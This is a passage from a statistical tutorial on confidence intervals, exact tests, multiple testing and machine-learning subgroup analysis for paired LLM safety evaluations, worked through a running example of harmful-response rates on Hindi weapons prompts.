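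The analyst chooses $\epsilon$, the probability that the bound fails. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes failure rarer but increases $\Delta$. The factor $3L/\epsilon$ comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average of a quantity to limit how often it can be large. The theorem is therefore very general, and has to allow for prediction errors that behave much worse than those of most real models. If the estimated weights have an upper limit, a refined version replaces $3L/\epsilon$ with $4L/\sqrt\epsilon$ and adds that limit to the first part in brackets.

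### The bound for a group of 100 prompts

In a paired design, the estimate is a plain average of the differences between the two versions, with no nuisance functions, so only the Berry–Esseen term remains. In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0875 and $\kappa^3$ is 0.0833, so $(\kappa/\sigma)^3$ is 3.2 and the term is $1.53/\sqrt n$.

| Prompts | Berry–Esseen term | Coverage that the bound ensures for a 95% interval |
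|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 64% |
| 500 | 0.068 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.034 | 88% |

For the group of 100, the bound guarantees only about 64% coverage, and guaranteeing 94% would take about 93,000 prompts. The true coverage with 100 prompts is already about 94%, calculated by using the running example's true rates to add up the probabilities of every outcome whose interval contains the true effect. The Berry–Esseen bound is much lower because it has to hold for every distribution with the same $\kappa/\sigma$, including much less favourable ones.

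Adding a learned outcome model makes the bound useless at this sample size. Suppose a coin flip decides which version answers each of the 100 prompts, and the evaluator uses five folds. The evaluator knows the weights, which are +2 and −2, so $r_\alpha=0$ and only the first part of $\Delta$ remains. The multiplier on that part, $\sqrt{\bar Q}+\bar\alpha$, is 4, and $\sigma$ is 0.52. The simplest outcome model predicts each version's average harmful rate in the other four folds. With about 40 responses per version, its typical error is about 4 percentage points. The middle term of the bound is then about $1.9/\epsilon$, or 38 if $\epsilon=0.05$. This term exceeds 1 for every possible $\epsilon$. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible value.

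The refined version does not help at this sample size either. Even for the average effect over all prompts, it would need on the order of a billion prompts to guarantee 90% coverage. Yet in this example the outcome model's errors increase the true standard error by only about 1%.

The theorem also uses the true $\sigma$, which an evaluator has to estimate. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh bound the error in the estimated variance separately. For the 100 paired prompts, the version of this second bound that holds with at least 95% probability allows the estimated variance to be wrong by 0.18, about twice the true variance of 0.0875.

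Qiu (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Bounds for Augmented Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators' Wald-Confidence Interval Coverage*, proves bounds on the coverage of confidence intervals that use an estimated variance, for randomised trials in which the researcher knows the propensity. Qiu points out that bounds based on the true variance do not directly limit the coverage of these intervals. In the best case, the gap between actual and nominal coverage shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, about as fast as for a plain average. The main results are rates with unspecified constants, so they give no coverage figure for 100 prompts.

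Qiu's analysis helps explain why cross-fitting improves coverage in moderate samples. If the outcome model converges slowly, the usual variance estimate tends to be slightly too large with cross-fitting, so the intervals are wider. Without cross-fitting, the estimate may be too small.

These theorems therefore give an evaluator reason to worry about skewed scores, extreme weights and poor prediction models. They do not guarantee that the interval for one group of 100 prompts has its stated coverage, though its actual coverage may be good.

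### Effects at a single feature value

Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh extend their theorem to the effect at one value of a continuous feature, such as a toxicity score of 0.8. Hardly any prompts have exactly that score, so the method averages over prompts with similar scores and gives more weight to the closest ones. The *bandwidth* $h$ sets how wide this range of scores is.

As the window narrows, $\sigma$ grows like $h^{-1/2}$ because fewer prompts contribute to the estimate. The Berry–Esseen term and the nuisance terms can grow at the same rate. The effective sample size is therefore roughly the number of prompts in the window, not the number in the whole evaluation. The same is true for a group fixed in advance. The Hindi weapons prompts are 5% of the sample, so their Berry–Esseen term is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times the term for all 2,000 prompts.

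A window also introduces a bias that a fixed group does not have, because the average effect over nearby prompts differs from the effect at the chosen value. If the effect is twice differentiable, halving the window cuts the theorem's bound on this bias by a factor of about 5.7 and raises the other terms by a factor of up to 1.4.

The paper's simulations show how much the bandwidth matters. Each dataset had 100 observations, and the researchers used five folds. They tried neural networks, random forests and the lasso (a regression method that drops weak predictors) with two sets of features, and estimated the effect at three values of one feature. With the two smaller bandwidths, the 95% intervals contained the true effect in 90% to 97% of 500 simulations. With the largest bandwidth, they contained it in 71% to 95%.

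The lowest figure came from a random forest at a point where the true effect was zero. With the largest bandwidth, its estimates averaged 0.04, more than the typical standard error of 0.03. With the smallest bandwidth, they averaged 0.00, and coverage was 94%.

These results are much better than the theorem can ensure at 100 observations, but they may not hold for safety scores, because untreated units in the simulations always had an outcome of zero and the noise in the other outcomes was normal. The 71% figure is still a reason for caution when plotting a system change's effect as a smooth curve against prompt length or toxicity. A wide window produces a smooth curve and narrow intervals, but the plot doesn't show the bias. Reporting the average effect for all prompts with toxicity above 0.8 avoids this problem, because the average is then the quantity of interest.

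### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Scores with a fixed range allow a simple exact guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the interval for the mean of each group when the features take a finite number of values. If every observation lies between $a$ and $b$, and group $k$ has $n_k$ observations with mean $\hat\mu_k$, the interval is

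$$\hat\mu_k\pm(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n_k}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at any sample size. Paired differences between yes/no scores range from −1 to 1, so their range has width $b-a=2$. For 95% coverage, the margin is 27 points with 100 prompts and 6 points with 2,000. If the observed fall were 5 points, even the interval for all 2,000 prompts would include zero, and excluding zero would take about 3,000 prompts.

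Hoeffding's inequality gives such wide intervals because it uses only the range of the scores. The intervals must be valid even if the system change improves the responses to half of the prompts and worsens the rest. The differences would then have a variance of 1, compared with 0.0875 in the running example.

An evaluator can get a better interval from the counts. The effect equals the share of prompts that get worse minus the share that improve. Clopper and Pearson (1934) give an exact interval for each share. If each interval has 97.5% coverage, both contain the true shares at least 95% of the time. Among the 100 Hindi weapons prompts, seven improve and two get worse, so the interval is 2.5% to 15.0% for the share that improves and 0.2% to 7.9% for the share that gets worse. The resulting interval for the effect is −14.8 to +5.4 points.

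| Method | Interval with 100 prompts (points) | Interval with 2,000 prompts (points) | 95% coverage holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −10.8 to +0.8 | −6.3 to −3.7 | In large samples |
| Two exact intervals combined | −14.8 to +5.4 | −7.1 to −2.9 | At every sample size |
| Hoeffding | −32.2 to +22.2 | −11.1 to +1.1 | At every sample size |

With 2,000 prompts, the combined interval is not much wider than the approximate one, and it shows that the instruction reduces harm. In a small group, the added certainty makes the combined interval almost twice as wide as the approximate one.

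To test only whether the effect differs from zero, the evaluator can use an exact version of *McNemar's test*, which considers just the prompts whose result changed. For seven changes in one direction and two in the other, the p-value is about 0.18, the same 18% given in the first section. The test needs no variance estimate or normal approximation.

However, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe exact methods as overly conservative and note that asymptotic methods often produce more false positives than they should. They recommend a compromise, the *mid-p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the running example, its p-value is 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test has no strict guarantee, so an evaluator who needs one should use the exact test.

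The exact test cannot reach the usual 5% level when fewer than six prompts change. With five changed prompts, the p-value is at least 0.06 even if all five improve. In about one sample in ten, fewer than six of the 100 Hindi weapons prompts would change.

If a coin flip assigns the versions, an evaluator can also use an exact test called a *randomisation test*. It compares the observed difference with the differences that other sequences of coin flips would have produced if the system change had no effect. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) uses some of the units in each subgroup to fit a shared model of the conditional effects and reserves the others for the tests. The p-values are valid even if the model is wrong, because their validity depends only on how the experiment assigned the treatment. A good model makes real effects easier to detect. For an evaluator who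 wants both machine learning and a strict guarantee in a small group, this method is more useful than a bound that exceeds 1.

### Ten prompts per topic

Groups in real safety benchmarks can be much smaller than 100. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* from 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. They wanted to balance the topics because, in the ten earlier datasets they examined, fraud and sexual content were common, while self-harm appeared about a third as often. They also wanted users to be able to focus on the topics that matter to them, since one developer may allow legal advice and another may not.

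Using the same number of requests for each topic stops common topics from dominating the overall score, but it doesn't make the result for a single topic precise. If a model refuses all ten requests on a topic, the exact 95% interval for its failure rate on that topic runs from 0% to 31%. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the evaluator would need 72 requests per topic with no failures, or about 3,200 across all 44 topics.

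Comparing two versions on one topic is harder still. The exact paired test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the system change alters the outcome for at least six of the ten requests, all in the same direction. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40% therefore could not reach significance.

Xie and colleagues also rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion techniques, ciphers and translations. This adds 8,800 prompts and brings each topic to 210, but those 210 are variations on ten requests. The intervals in this section assume independent prompts, so they would be too narrow if an evaluator treated all 210 as independent. The benchmark is better suited to comparisons across all 440 requests, or across broad domains that combine several topics, than to conclusions about a single topic.

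### Better approximations for small groups

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem (the result behind the normal approximation) when they have fewer than a few hundred data points. They add that the same problem arises when an evaluator divides a large benchmark into small tasks and reports each one separately.

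The evidence comes from simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. For each setting, the simulations drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets of each size for every rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed data, also had poor coverage. The usual interval has zero width when a model gets all the questions right or all of them wrong, as it would for a SORRY-Bench topic where the model refuses all ten requests.

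The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas harmful rates in safety evaluations are often close to zero, where the normal approximation is less accurate. For the new version's 5% harmful rate in one group of the running example, the usual interval covers the truth only about 88% of the time. The interval for the paired difference covers it about 94% of the time, because improvements and deteriorations partly balance each other and make the distribution less skewed. An accurate interval for one quantity therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate interval for another from the same data.

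For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one, using the variance that each candidate rate would imply. It covers a 5% harmful rate about 97% of the time with 100 prompts. The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, observing $s$ harmful responses among $n$ gives the distribution

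$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\;1+n-s),$$

and the interval contains its middle 95%. After ten refusals in ten attempts, both methods give an upper limit of about 28%, slightly below the exact interval's 31%.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues model the two versions' success rates and the correlation between their answers. They draw 10,000 combinations of these values from the prior and weight each by how well it fits the data. In their simulations with small samples, the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true value much less often than intended. A simpler Bayesian calculation for the running example puts a uniform prior on the shares of prompts that improve, get worse and stay the same. For the group of 100, this gives an interval from about −11.5 to +1 points, close to the usual interval.

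These Bayesian results could depend on the prior, because the main simulations favoured the Bayesian method by drawing the true rates from the same prior it used. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases in which models performed better or worse than the prior suggested. Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as high as that of the usual intervals, and was often better with small samples.

The Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior distribution of rates, but unlike exact intervals, they can have lower coverage for a particular true rate. For routine reporting on groups of about 100 prompts, Wilson or Bayesian intervals seem sensible. If a decision depends on a strict limit, such as a release rule requiring a failure rate below 5%, an exact interval is safer.

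### Why fixed groups are easier than individual feature values

Exact intervals exist for a group that the evaluator fixes in advance, but a causal forest estimates the effect at each combination of feature values. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether an exact guarantee is also possible at this level of detail. The outcome is yes or no, and the interval must cover the probability of a yes at a newly drawn prompt's feature values 95% of the time, for every possible distribution of the data. This coverage is averaged over new prompts, which is a weaker requirement than 95% coverage at each combination of feature values.

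Barber proves that such intervals cannot become precise if the features are continuous, so that no two prompts share the same values. Comparing two populations shows why. In the first, every prompt has a 10% chance of getting a harmful response. In the second, 10% of prompts always get one and the rest never do, and the two kinds of prompt are scattered at random across the feature values.

With one response to each prompt, samples from the two populations look the same. But the true harmful rate at a given feature value is 10% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second. An interval valid for both must therefore usually contain 0% when the new prompt's response is safe and 100% when it is harmful. By Barber's theorem, any interval that covers the probability at least 95% of the time must also cover the yes/no outcome at least 95% of the time.

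This sets a minimum on the interval's average length. If the harmful rate is the same value $t\le\tfrac12$ for every prompt, and the interval may miss with probability $\alpha<\tfrac12$, the minimum is

$$\ell(t,\alpha)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t}{2\alpha}, & t\le\alpha,\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t}, & t>\alpha.\end{cases}$$

In the running example, 95% intervals must have an average length of at least 50 percentage points for the new version's rate of 5%, and at least 75 points for the old version's rate of 10%. These minimums do not depend on the sample size, so more prompts would not lower them. By contrast, if ten responses are harmful in one fixed group of 100 prompts, the exact interval for the old version's rate in that group runs from 5% to 18%.

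Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the result to outcomes other than yes or no, so it applies to paired differences. In the running example, 91% of the differences are zero, so an interval that contains a new prompt's difference 95% of the time must contain zero at least 94% of the time. A distribution-free interval could therefore almost never show that the instruction reduces harm at a particular value of a continuous feature, however many prompts the evaluator collected.

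Fixed groups avoid this problem because the evaluator is estimating an average. In both of the populations above, the average harmful rate in a large group is 10%, so the evaluator does not need to know which population is real. Each additional prompt in the group also provides direct information about that average, whereas no additional prompt will have exactly the same toxicity score and embedding as the prompt of interest.

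Wager and Athey's theorem avoids Barber's result by assuming that effects change gradually with the features, which excludes the second population. With one response per prompt, the data cannot confirm this assumption. A forest's interval for a particular kind of prompt therefore depends on it, while the interval for a fixed group does not.

Features with many possible values fall between these cases. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that distribution-free intervals can shrink only if $M$, the number of distinct feature combinations that make up most of the population, is well below $n^2$. Beyond that point, a sample will rarely contain the same combination twice. The running example's 20 combinations of language and harm category are far below the limit of 4 million for 2,000 prompts, but 22 yes/no features would exceed it if every combination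 were equally common. Below the limit, the shortest possible length is proportional to $M^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. The intervals can therefore shrink even when $M$ is larger than $n$ and most combinations never appear in the sample, although coverage again holds only on average over new prompts.

Barber suggests targeting a simplified version of the conditional rate instead of the rate itself. The average effect in each leaf of an honest tree is one such target. The evaluator can compute an exact interval for it from the estimation half of the data without assuming smoothness, but the guarantee applies to one leaf at a time.

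Effects on individual units are harder to bound than average effects. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that any distribution-free prediction set for individual effects must have infinite expected length. Their argument depends on observing only one of each unit's two potential outcomes, as is usual in a study. A paired design provides both outcomes, and with yes/no scores their difference always lies between −1 and 1.

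Collecting repeated responses to the same prompt also helps, because it lets the evaluator distinguish a prompt with a 10% risk from one that always or never draws a harmful response. Consider one of the risky prompts in the first section, whose harmful rate falls from 60% to 30%. With 100 independent responses from each version, the estimated fall would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall of that size. The result would apply only to that exact wording, and Barber's limit would still apply to untested prompts.

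## Subgroups named in advance and subgroups found in the data

The exact intervals for a group of 100 prompts hold only if the evaluator chose the group before seeing any results. A *named* group meets this condition. If the evaluator decides beforehand to report on Hindi prompts about weapons, the interval supports a direct claim about the effect on such prompts. A *found* group is defined from the results, as when a causal forest predicts that a system change raises harm on one kind of prompt. The evaluator cannot use the same data to confirm that prediction.

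Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 189 randomised trials from leading economics journals and found that 76 reported effects for at least one subgroup. They advise researchers to name in advance any group that matters to them, because searching for subgroups requires more data to detect the same difference.

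### Testing many named groups

Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests whether the effect in each of the 20 groups differs from the true average of −5 points. It never does, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

Naming the groups in advance doesn't change this figure. Imai notes that pre-registration (publishing the planned analyses beforehand) solves problems of commitment and transparency but not the statistical problem of multiple testing. An evaluator can address multiple testing by controlling either the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability of at least one false finding, or the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of findings that are false. Controlling the family-wise rate suits a public statement that a system change harms speakers of one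 language. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, so it suits screening for groups to test with more prompts.

*Simultaneous intervals* control the family-wise error rate, so in 95% of studies, all 20 intervals contain their true effects. The simplest version, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% error equally among the groups, so each interval has 99.75% coverage.

| Groups named | Standard errors on each side | Interval for one group of 100 (points) | Prompts per group for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
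|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | −10.8 to +0.8 | 275 |
| 4 | 2.50 | −12.4 to +2.4 | 390 |
| 20 | 3.02 | −13.9 to +3.9 | 520 |

With these intervals, the evaluator can pick the worst of the 20 groups after seeing the results and report its interval, because the coverage guarantee holds for all 20 at once. With only about nine changed prompts in each group, the normal approximation is unreliable this far into the tails, so exact intervals at the 99.75% level are safer.

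### Significant in one group but not in another

Evaluators often compare groups by checking which effects are statistically significant, but this can suggest differences that don't exist. The fall in harmful responses may be significant for English weapons prompts but not for Hindi ones even if the instruction works equally well in both languages. In the running example, each group's true fall of 5 points reaches significance only about 40% of the time, so two groups with identical effects would give one significant and one non-significant result in nearly half of all samples.

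The right test uses the difference between the two estimates:

$$z=\frac{\hat\tau_A-\hat\tau_B}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}}.$$

Suppose the estimated effects in two groups of 100 prompts are −8 and −3 points, each with a standard error of 3. The first is significant and the second is not, but their difference of 5 points has a standard error of 4.2 and a p-value of 0.24. With groups of this size, the true difference would have to be about 12 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

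Twenty groups allow 190 pairwise comparisons. A single test of whether the effects differ at all avoids most of the multiple-comparisons problem. The test measures how far each group's estimate is from the overall estimate in standard errors, squares these distances, and compares their sum with a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. A significant result shows that some effects differ, but not which ones.

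### A general procedure for found groups

Simultaneous intervals need a list of groups, and a causal forest searches through far too many combinations of features to list. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues propose a procedure that works with a forest or any other method that predicts effects:

1. Divide the prompts at random into a training part and an evaluation part.
2. On the training part, fit a model $S(x)$ that predicts the effect for prompts with features $x$.
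3. On the evaluation part, estimate how these predictions relate to the true effects.
4. Repeat the first three steps for many random divisions, and combine the results.

The third step produces three summaries. The *best linear predictor* is the straight line in $S(X)$ that comes closest to the conditional effect $\tau(X)$:

$$\beta_1+\beta_2\,\bigl(S(X)-E[S(X)]\bigr),\qquad \beta_2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau(X),S(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(S(X))}.$$

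Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect. The slope $\beta_2$ is 1 if differences in the predictions match differences in the true effects on average, and 0 if the predictions are noise or the effects do not vary. In a paired design, the evaluator can estimate both by regressing the differences $D_i$ on the predictions.

Suppose a model predicts −9 points for half the prompts and −1 for the other half, when the true effects are −6 and −4. The model ranks the two halves correctly but exaggerates the gap, so the slope is 0.25. If the evaluator trains on two thirds of the 2,000 prompts and evaluates on the other 667, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.29, too large to distinguish 0.25 from zero.

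To estimate *sorted group effects*, the evaluator ranks the evaluation prompts by predicted effect, divides them into groups of equal size, such as fifths, and estimates the average effect in each group. The main test is whether the average effects in the top and bottom fifths differ. In the running example, each fifth would contain 133 evaluation prompts, and the true difference would have to be about 10 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

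*Classification analysis* compares the average features of the prompts predicted to be most and least affected, such as their length or the share in Hindi. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, notes that this describes the predictions but doesn't test them, so it is mainly useful after another test has shown that the predictions capture real differences.

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the procedure to a childhood immunisation programme in Haryana, India, that combined small incentives, text-message reminders and local ambassadors. They compared 25 villages that received the full package with 78 that did not, and recorded 36 characteristics of each village. With one of their two best prediction methods, the package added an average of 2.8 measles vaccinations per village per month. It added 13.2 in the fifth of villages where it was predicted to help most,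 and reduced vaccinations by 8.0 in the fifth where it was predicted to help least. The 95% interval for the difference between these two groups was 13.7 to 29.7.

The villages that benefited most had lower immunisation rates beforehand. The research plan had listed broad types of characteristics to examine, but the researchers had no specific theory of where the package would work best. They caution that low immunisation may be a proxy for some other cause.

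### What the procedure assumes about the predictor

The predictor can be biased, and its predictions don't have to approach the true effects even with unlimited data. Wager and Athey's theorem for forests requires smooth effects and a small, fixed number of features. Chernozhukov and colleagues avoid such conditions because they use the evaluation part to measure only average effects in groups.

They do assume that the units are independent draws from one population and that the researcher knows the assignment probabilities, which must not be close to 0 or 1. The evaluation part of the data must also be large enough for the normal approximation to be accurate. A paired design removes the assumption about assignment probabilities.

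The top fifth contains the prompts that the predictor ranks highest, not necessarily those with the largest true effects. If the fifths show similar effects, the system change may affect all prompts equally, or the predictor may be poor, so this result is weak evidence that no group gets worse.

A simulation shows why the evaluation step is necessary. Chernozhukov and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 observations of a treatment that had no effect on anyone, and the forest predicted widely varying effects. On the other 500 observations, the best linear predictor removed 68% of the forest's error, and the test did not reject the hypothesis that the effect was zero for everyone.

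### Combining many splits

Using a single random split wastes data, and another split can give a different result. Chernozhukov and colleagues use about 250 splits and report the median estimate, the median p-value and the medians of the confidence interval's lower and upper limits.

If no effect exists, the median p-value falls below 0.05 in at most 10% of studies, so the false-alarm rate is at most twice the nominal level. Each division has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and the median is below 0.05 only if at least half of the divisions give such a value. Because the share of such divisions averages 5% across studies, it can reach 50% in at most one study out of ten. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% in large samples under a further condition, which they consider plausible but cannot derive from simpler assumptions. They do not recommend doubling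 the p-values, because the method was already conservative in their simulations.

Using each prompt for evaluation once, as in cross-fitting, and pooling the results would be more efficient, but the obvious way of doing this is wrong when the data are divided into folds only once. Wager simulated experiments with 1,000 units, trained causal forests on four fifths of the data and tested the predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

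| How the five tests are combined | False alarms when effects do not vary | Detection of a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| As if they were independent | 9.7% | 83% |
| Median p-value | 0.2% | 21% |
| Sequential | 5.2% | 66% |

The tests are not independent because each fold helps train the forests tested on the other folds. When effects do not vary, these forests fit only noise, and the dependence becomes severe. The *sequential* method avoids this by training each forest only on earlier folds. It trains a forest on fold one and tests it on fold two, then trains a forest on folds one and two and tests it on fold three, and so on.

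Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"*, point out that the median over five folds is not the method they propose. Their own method, with 100 divisions and a third of the data used for evaluation each time, detected the difference 41% of the time. The sequential method, repeated over 100 divisions, detected it 65% of the time, with false alarms in 0.03% of simulations. Repetition also corrected the false-alarm rate of the method that treats the folds as independent, which then detected the difference most often, 84% of the time, with false alarms in 0.8% of simulations. Chernozhukov and colleagues do not expect this advantage when a model cannot learn the true effects quickly.

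Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for averages over repeated cross-fitting. The theorem allows any prediction method whose fitted model converges as the sample grows, at any rate and to any limit. The resulting estimates use all the data for evaluation, and in simulations they detected varying effects more often than earlier methods. But Fava warns that ordinary normal intervals can cover the true value too rarely when the fitted model converges to a constant. A model of effects should converge to a constant when a system change affects all prompts equally, so an evaluator needs Fava's separate correction for such cases.

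### What Imai and Li count as random

Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, also estimate sorted group effects with an arbitrary predictor, but they need only one division into folds. Their variance formula for the cross-fitted effect in group $k$ accounts for the overlap between training and evaluation data:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\gamma_k)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat\gamma_k^{(\ell)}\bigr)-\frac{L-1}{L}\,E[V_k^2].$$

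The first term is the variance of the estimate from one of the $L$ folds. The second is the gain from averaging, where $V_k^2$ measures how much the estimates vary between folds.

The two approaches differ in what they hold fixed.

| | Chernozhukov and colleagues | Imai and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as random | Evaluation data, and which division the researcher draws | Sampling of all units, treatment assignment and division into folds |
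| Effect being estimated | Median over divisions of the data in hand | Average over all training samples of the same size |
| Main condition for intervals | Effect varies little between divisions | Predictor's group effects stabilise quickly as training data grow |

Imai and Li's intervals describe a prediction method, such as "a causal forest trained on 1,600 prompts", rather than one fitted forest. They suit an evaluator who wants to know whether forests can find vulnerable prompts. They are less suitable for a developer who plans to route requests with a particular forest, because that forest could be worse than average. In a paired evaluation, prediction noise contributes randomness but treatment assignment does not.

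Imai and Li also require the effect to change continuously with the score at the cut-offs between groups. Without this continuity, the bias may shrink no faster than the standard error. With only four languages and five harm categories, the score takes at most 20 values, so the effect can jump between them. The evaluator should then define groups by fixed score values instead of fifths.

Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"*, compared the two approaches in simulations with 100 to 2,500 observations. The repeated-split intervals were conservative, containing the true effect nearly 100% of the time, and took about 40 times as much computation as Imai and Li's own intervals, which were also conservative, but less so.

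However, a researcher who divides the data only once can try several random seeds and keep the most favourable result. In the simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues, where the true difference between two sorted groups was zero, keeping the best of five seeds raised the average estimate to 0.14 with Imai and Li's method and to 0.03 with the median of 100 divisions. An evaluator who uses a single division should fix the seed in advance.

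Neither approach lets the evaluator choose the size of the group after seeing the results. Someone might rank prompts by predicted harm, try the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and report whichever shows the worst effect. In Imai's simulations of this kind of search with causal forests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 84% of the time with 100 observations and 72% of the time with 2,500. Bands that cover every possible cut-off at once contained it 95% to 96% of the time.

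### How well 18 methods predict individual effects

All these procedures work better with a good predictor. *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials* (Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 methods on simulated data that resembled two US education trials, one with 1,764 high-school students and the other with 2,397 college students.

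The true effect on each student is unknown, so the researchers fitted nine methods to the real trials and treated each method's predictions as the truth in a separate set of simulations. They used all nine so that no single method had a general advantage. They then drew experiments of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 students, trained every method with 6 to 27 features, and compared its predictions with the true effects on 10,000 other students.

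| Method | Typical error (median method = 100) | Rank correlation with true effects | Scenarios in which it beat the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian additive regression trees, one model for both versions | 83 | 0.55 | 97% |
| Causal forest | 90 | 0.52 | 95% |
| R-learner with lasso | 90 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Average effect for everyone | 109 | – | – |
| Double machine learning | 131 | 0.42 | 39% |
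| Linear regression with all pairwise interactions | 283 | 0.27 | 3% |

The best method predicts the outcome by adding up many small trees, with the treatment as one of the features. It then estimates the effect by subtracting the prediction without treatment from the prediction with it. It explained only 41% of the variation in true effects. Miratrix and colleagues conclude that no method predicts individual effects accurately, although several can help identify who benefits most. With a rank correlation of 0.5, about 55% to 65% of the students in the predicted top fifth belonged there.

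The poor result for double machine learning is consistent with its good performance for average effects. The study used a version called a DR-learner, and random assignment had already removed any confounding. The DR-learner was especially unstable in small samples, and its error fell by 53% as the sample grew from 1,000 to 5,000 students.

The ranking is a reasonable guide to which methods to try on prompts, but the accuracy figures may not transfer. A paired evaluation has an advantage over these trials, in which each student experienced only one condition. In the running example, 2,000 prompts with a response from each version give as much information about the average effect as 6,300 prompts with one response each.

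Other differences make effects on prompts harder to estimate. Harmful responses are usually much rarer than outcomes such as full-time employment, so each prompt provides less information about the effect. The simulated effects also depended only on six recorded features, whereas a prompt's effect may depend on wording that no feature captures. For yes/no outcomes, the researchers set the variation in effects to 10 percentage points. The variation is about 11 points in the version of the running example where one prompt in six is risky, but a model can predict it only if the recorded features distinguish risky prompts from safe ones. The study did not test confidence intervals or estimates of group effects, so it provides no evidence about coverage.

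### A forest finds that long Hindi prompts get worse

Suppose the evaluator fits a causal forest to all 2,000 paired differences, with prompt length as an extra feature, and the forest predicts that the instruction increases harm on long Hindi prompts. The sample contains 60 Hindi prompts of more than 2,000 characters. The response changed from safe to harmful on five of them and from harmful to safe on one, so the harmful rate on these prompts rose by 6.7 points, while the overall rate fell by 5 points.

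If the true effect were −5 points for every kind of prompt, a group of 60 named in advance would show a rise this large only about once in 800 samples. But the forest compared many groups. The chance that at least one would show such a rise is 12% with 100 independent groups and 47% with 500. The forest's candidate groups overlap, so it is hard to say how many independent groups they amount to. The result justifies collecting more data but is not yet a safety finding.

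To turn the found group into one named in advance, the evaluator should now write down its exact definition (including how to measure length and whether Hindi in Latin script counts), the outcome and the test, and then collect new long Hindi prompts. The evaluator should also check that the judge scores long Hindi responses accurately.

The harmful rate must rise on the new prompts, with an interval that excludes zero. A different effect from the one on other prompts isn't enough, because an instruction that reduces harm by 1 point on long Hindi prompts and by 5 points elsewhere improves both. If the true rise were 6.7 points, about 170 new prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the search probably exaggerated the rise, so planning for half of it is safer and takes about 630 prompts.

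To show that the problem is specific to long Hindi prompts, the evaluator would also have to compare them with short Hindi prompts and with long prompts in other languages, because the instruction might fail on all long prompts. With 500 prompts in each of four sets (long and short, Hindi and English), the test of whether length matters more in Hindi could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

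Even a clear difference would not show that length is the cause. Long Hindi prompts might more often present a request as fiction, just as low immunisation rates in Haryana might be a proxy for some other factor. The evaluator could test length directly by writing a short and a long version of each request. Knowing the cause would help fix the problem, but a confirmed rise in harm is a safety finding whatever the cause.

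The developer can act on the suspicion before there is this much evidence, without reporting it as a fact. This matters for safety work, where missing a real problem can be worse than a false alarm. The developer could keep the old system prompt for long Hindi prompts while the evaluator collects more of them. These prompts are 3% of the sample, so this would do little harm if the suspicion proved wrong.

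New prompts are also much cheaper than new patients or villages. Researchers need elaborate ways of reusing data mainly because they can rarely repeat a trial. An evaluator who can obtain 630 new prompts can use the ordinary paired test, and repeated splitting is better kept for cases where suitable prompts are scarce. If the new estimate were a fall of 1 point, its interval would run from about −3.3 to +1.3, which would rule out the rise the forest suggested but still allow a rise of up to about 1.3 points.

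## How the two versions are assigned to prompts

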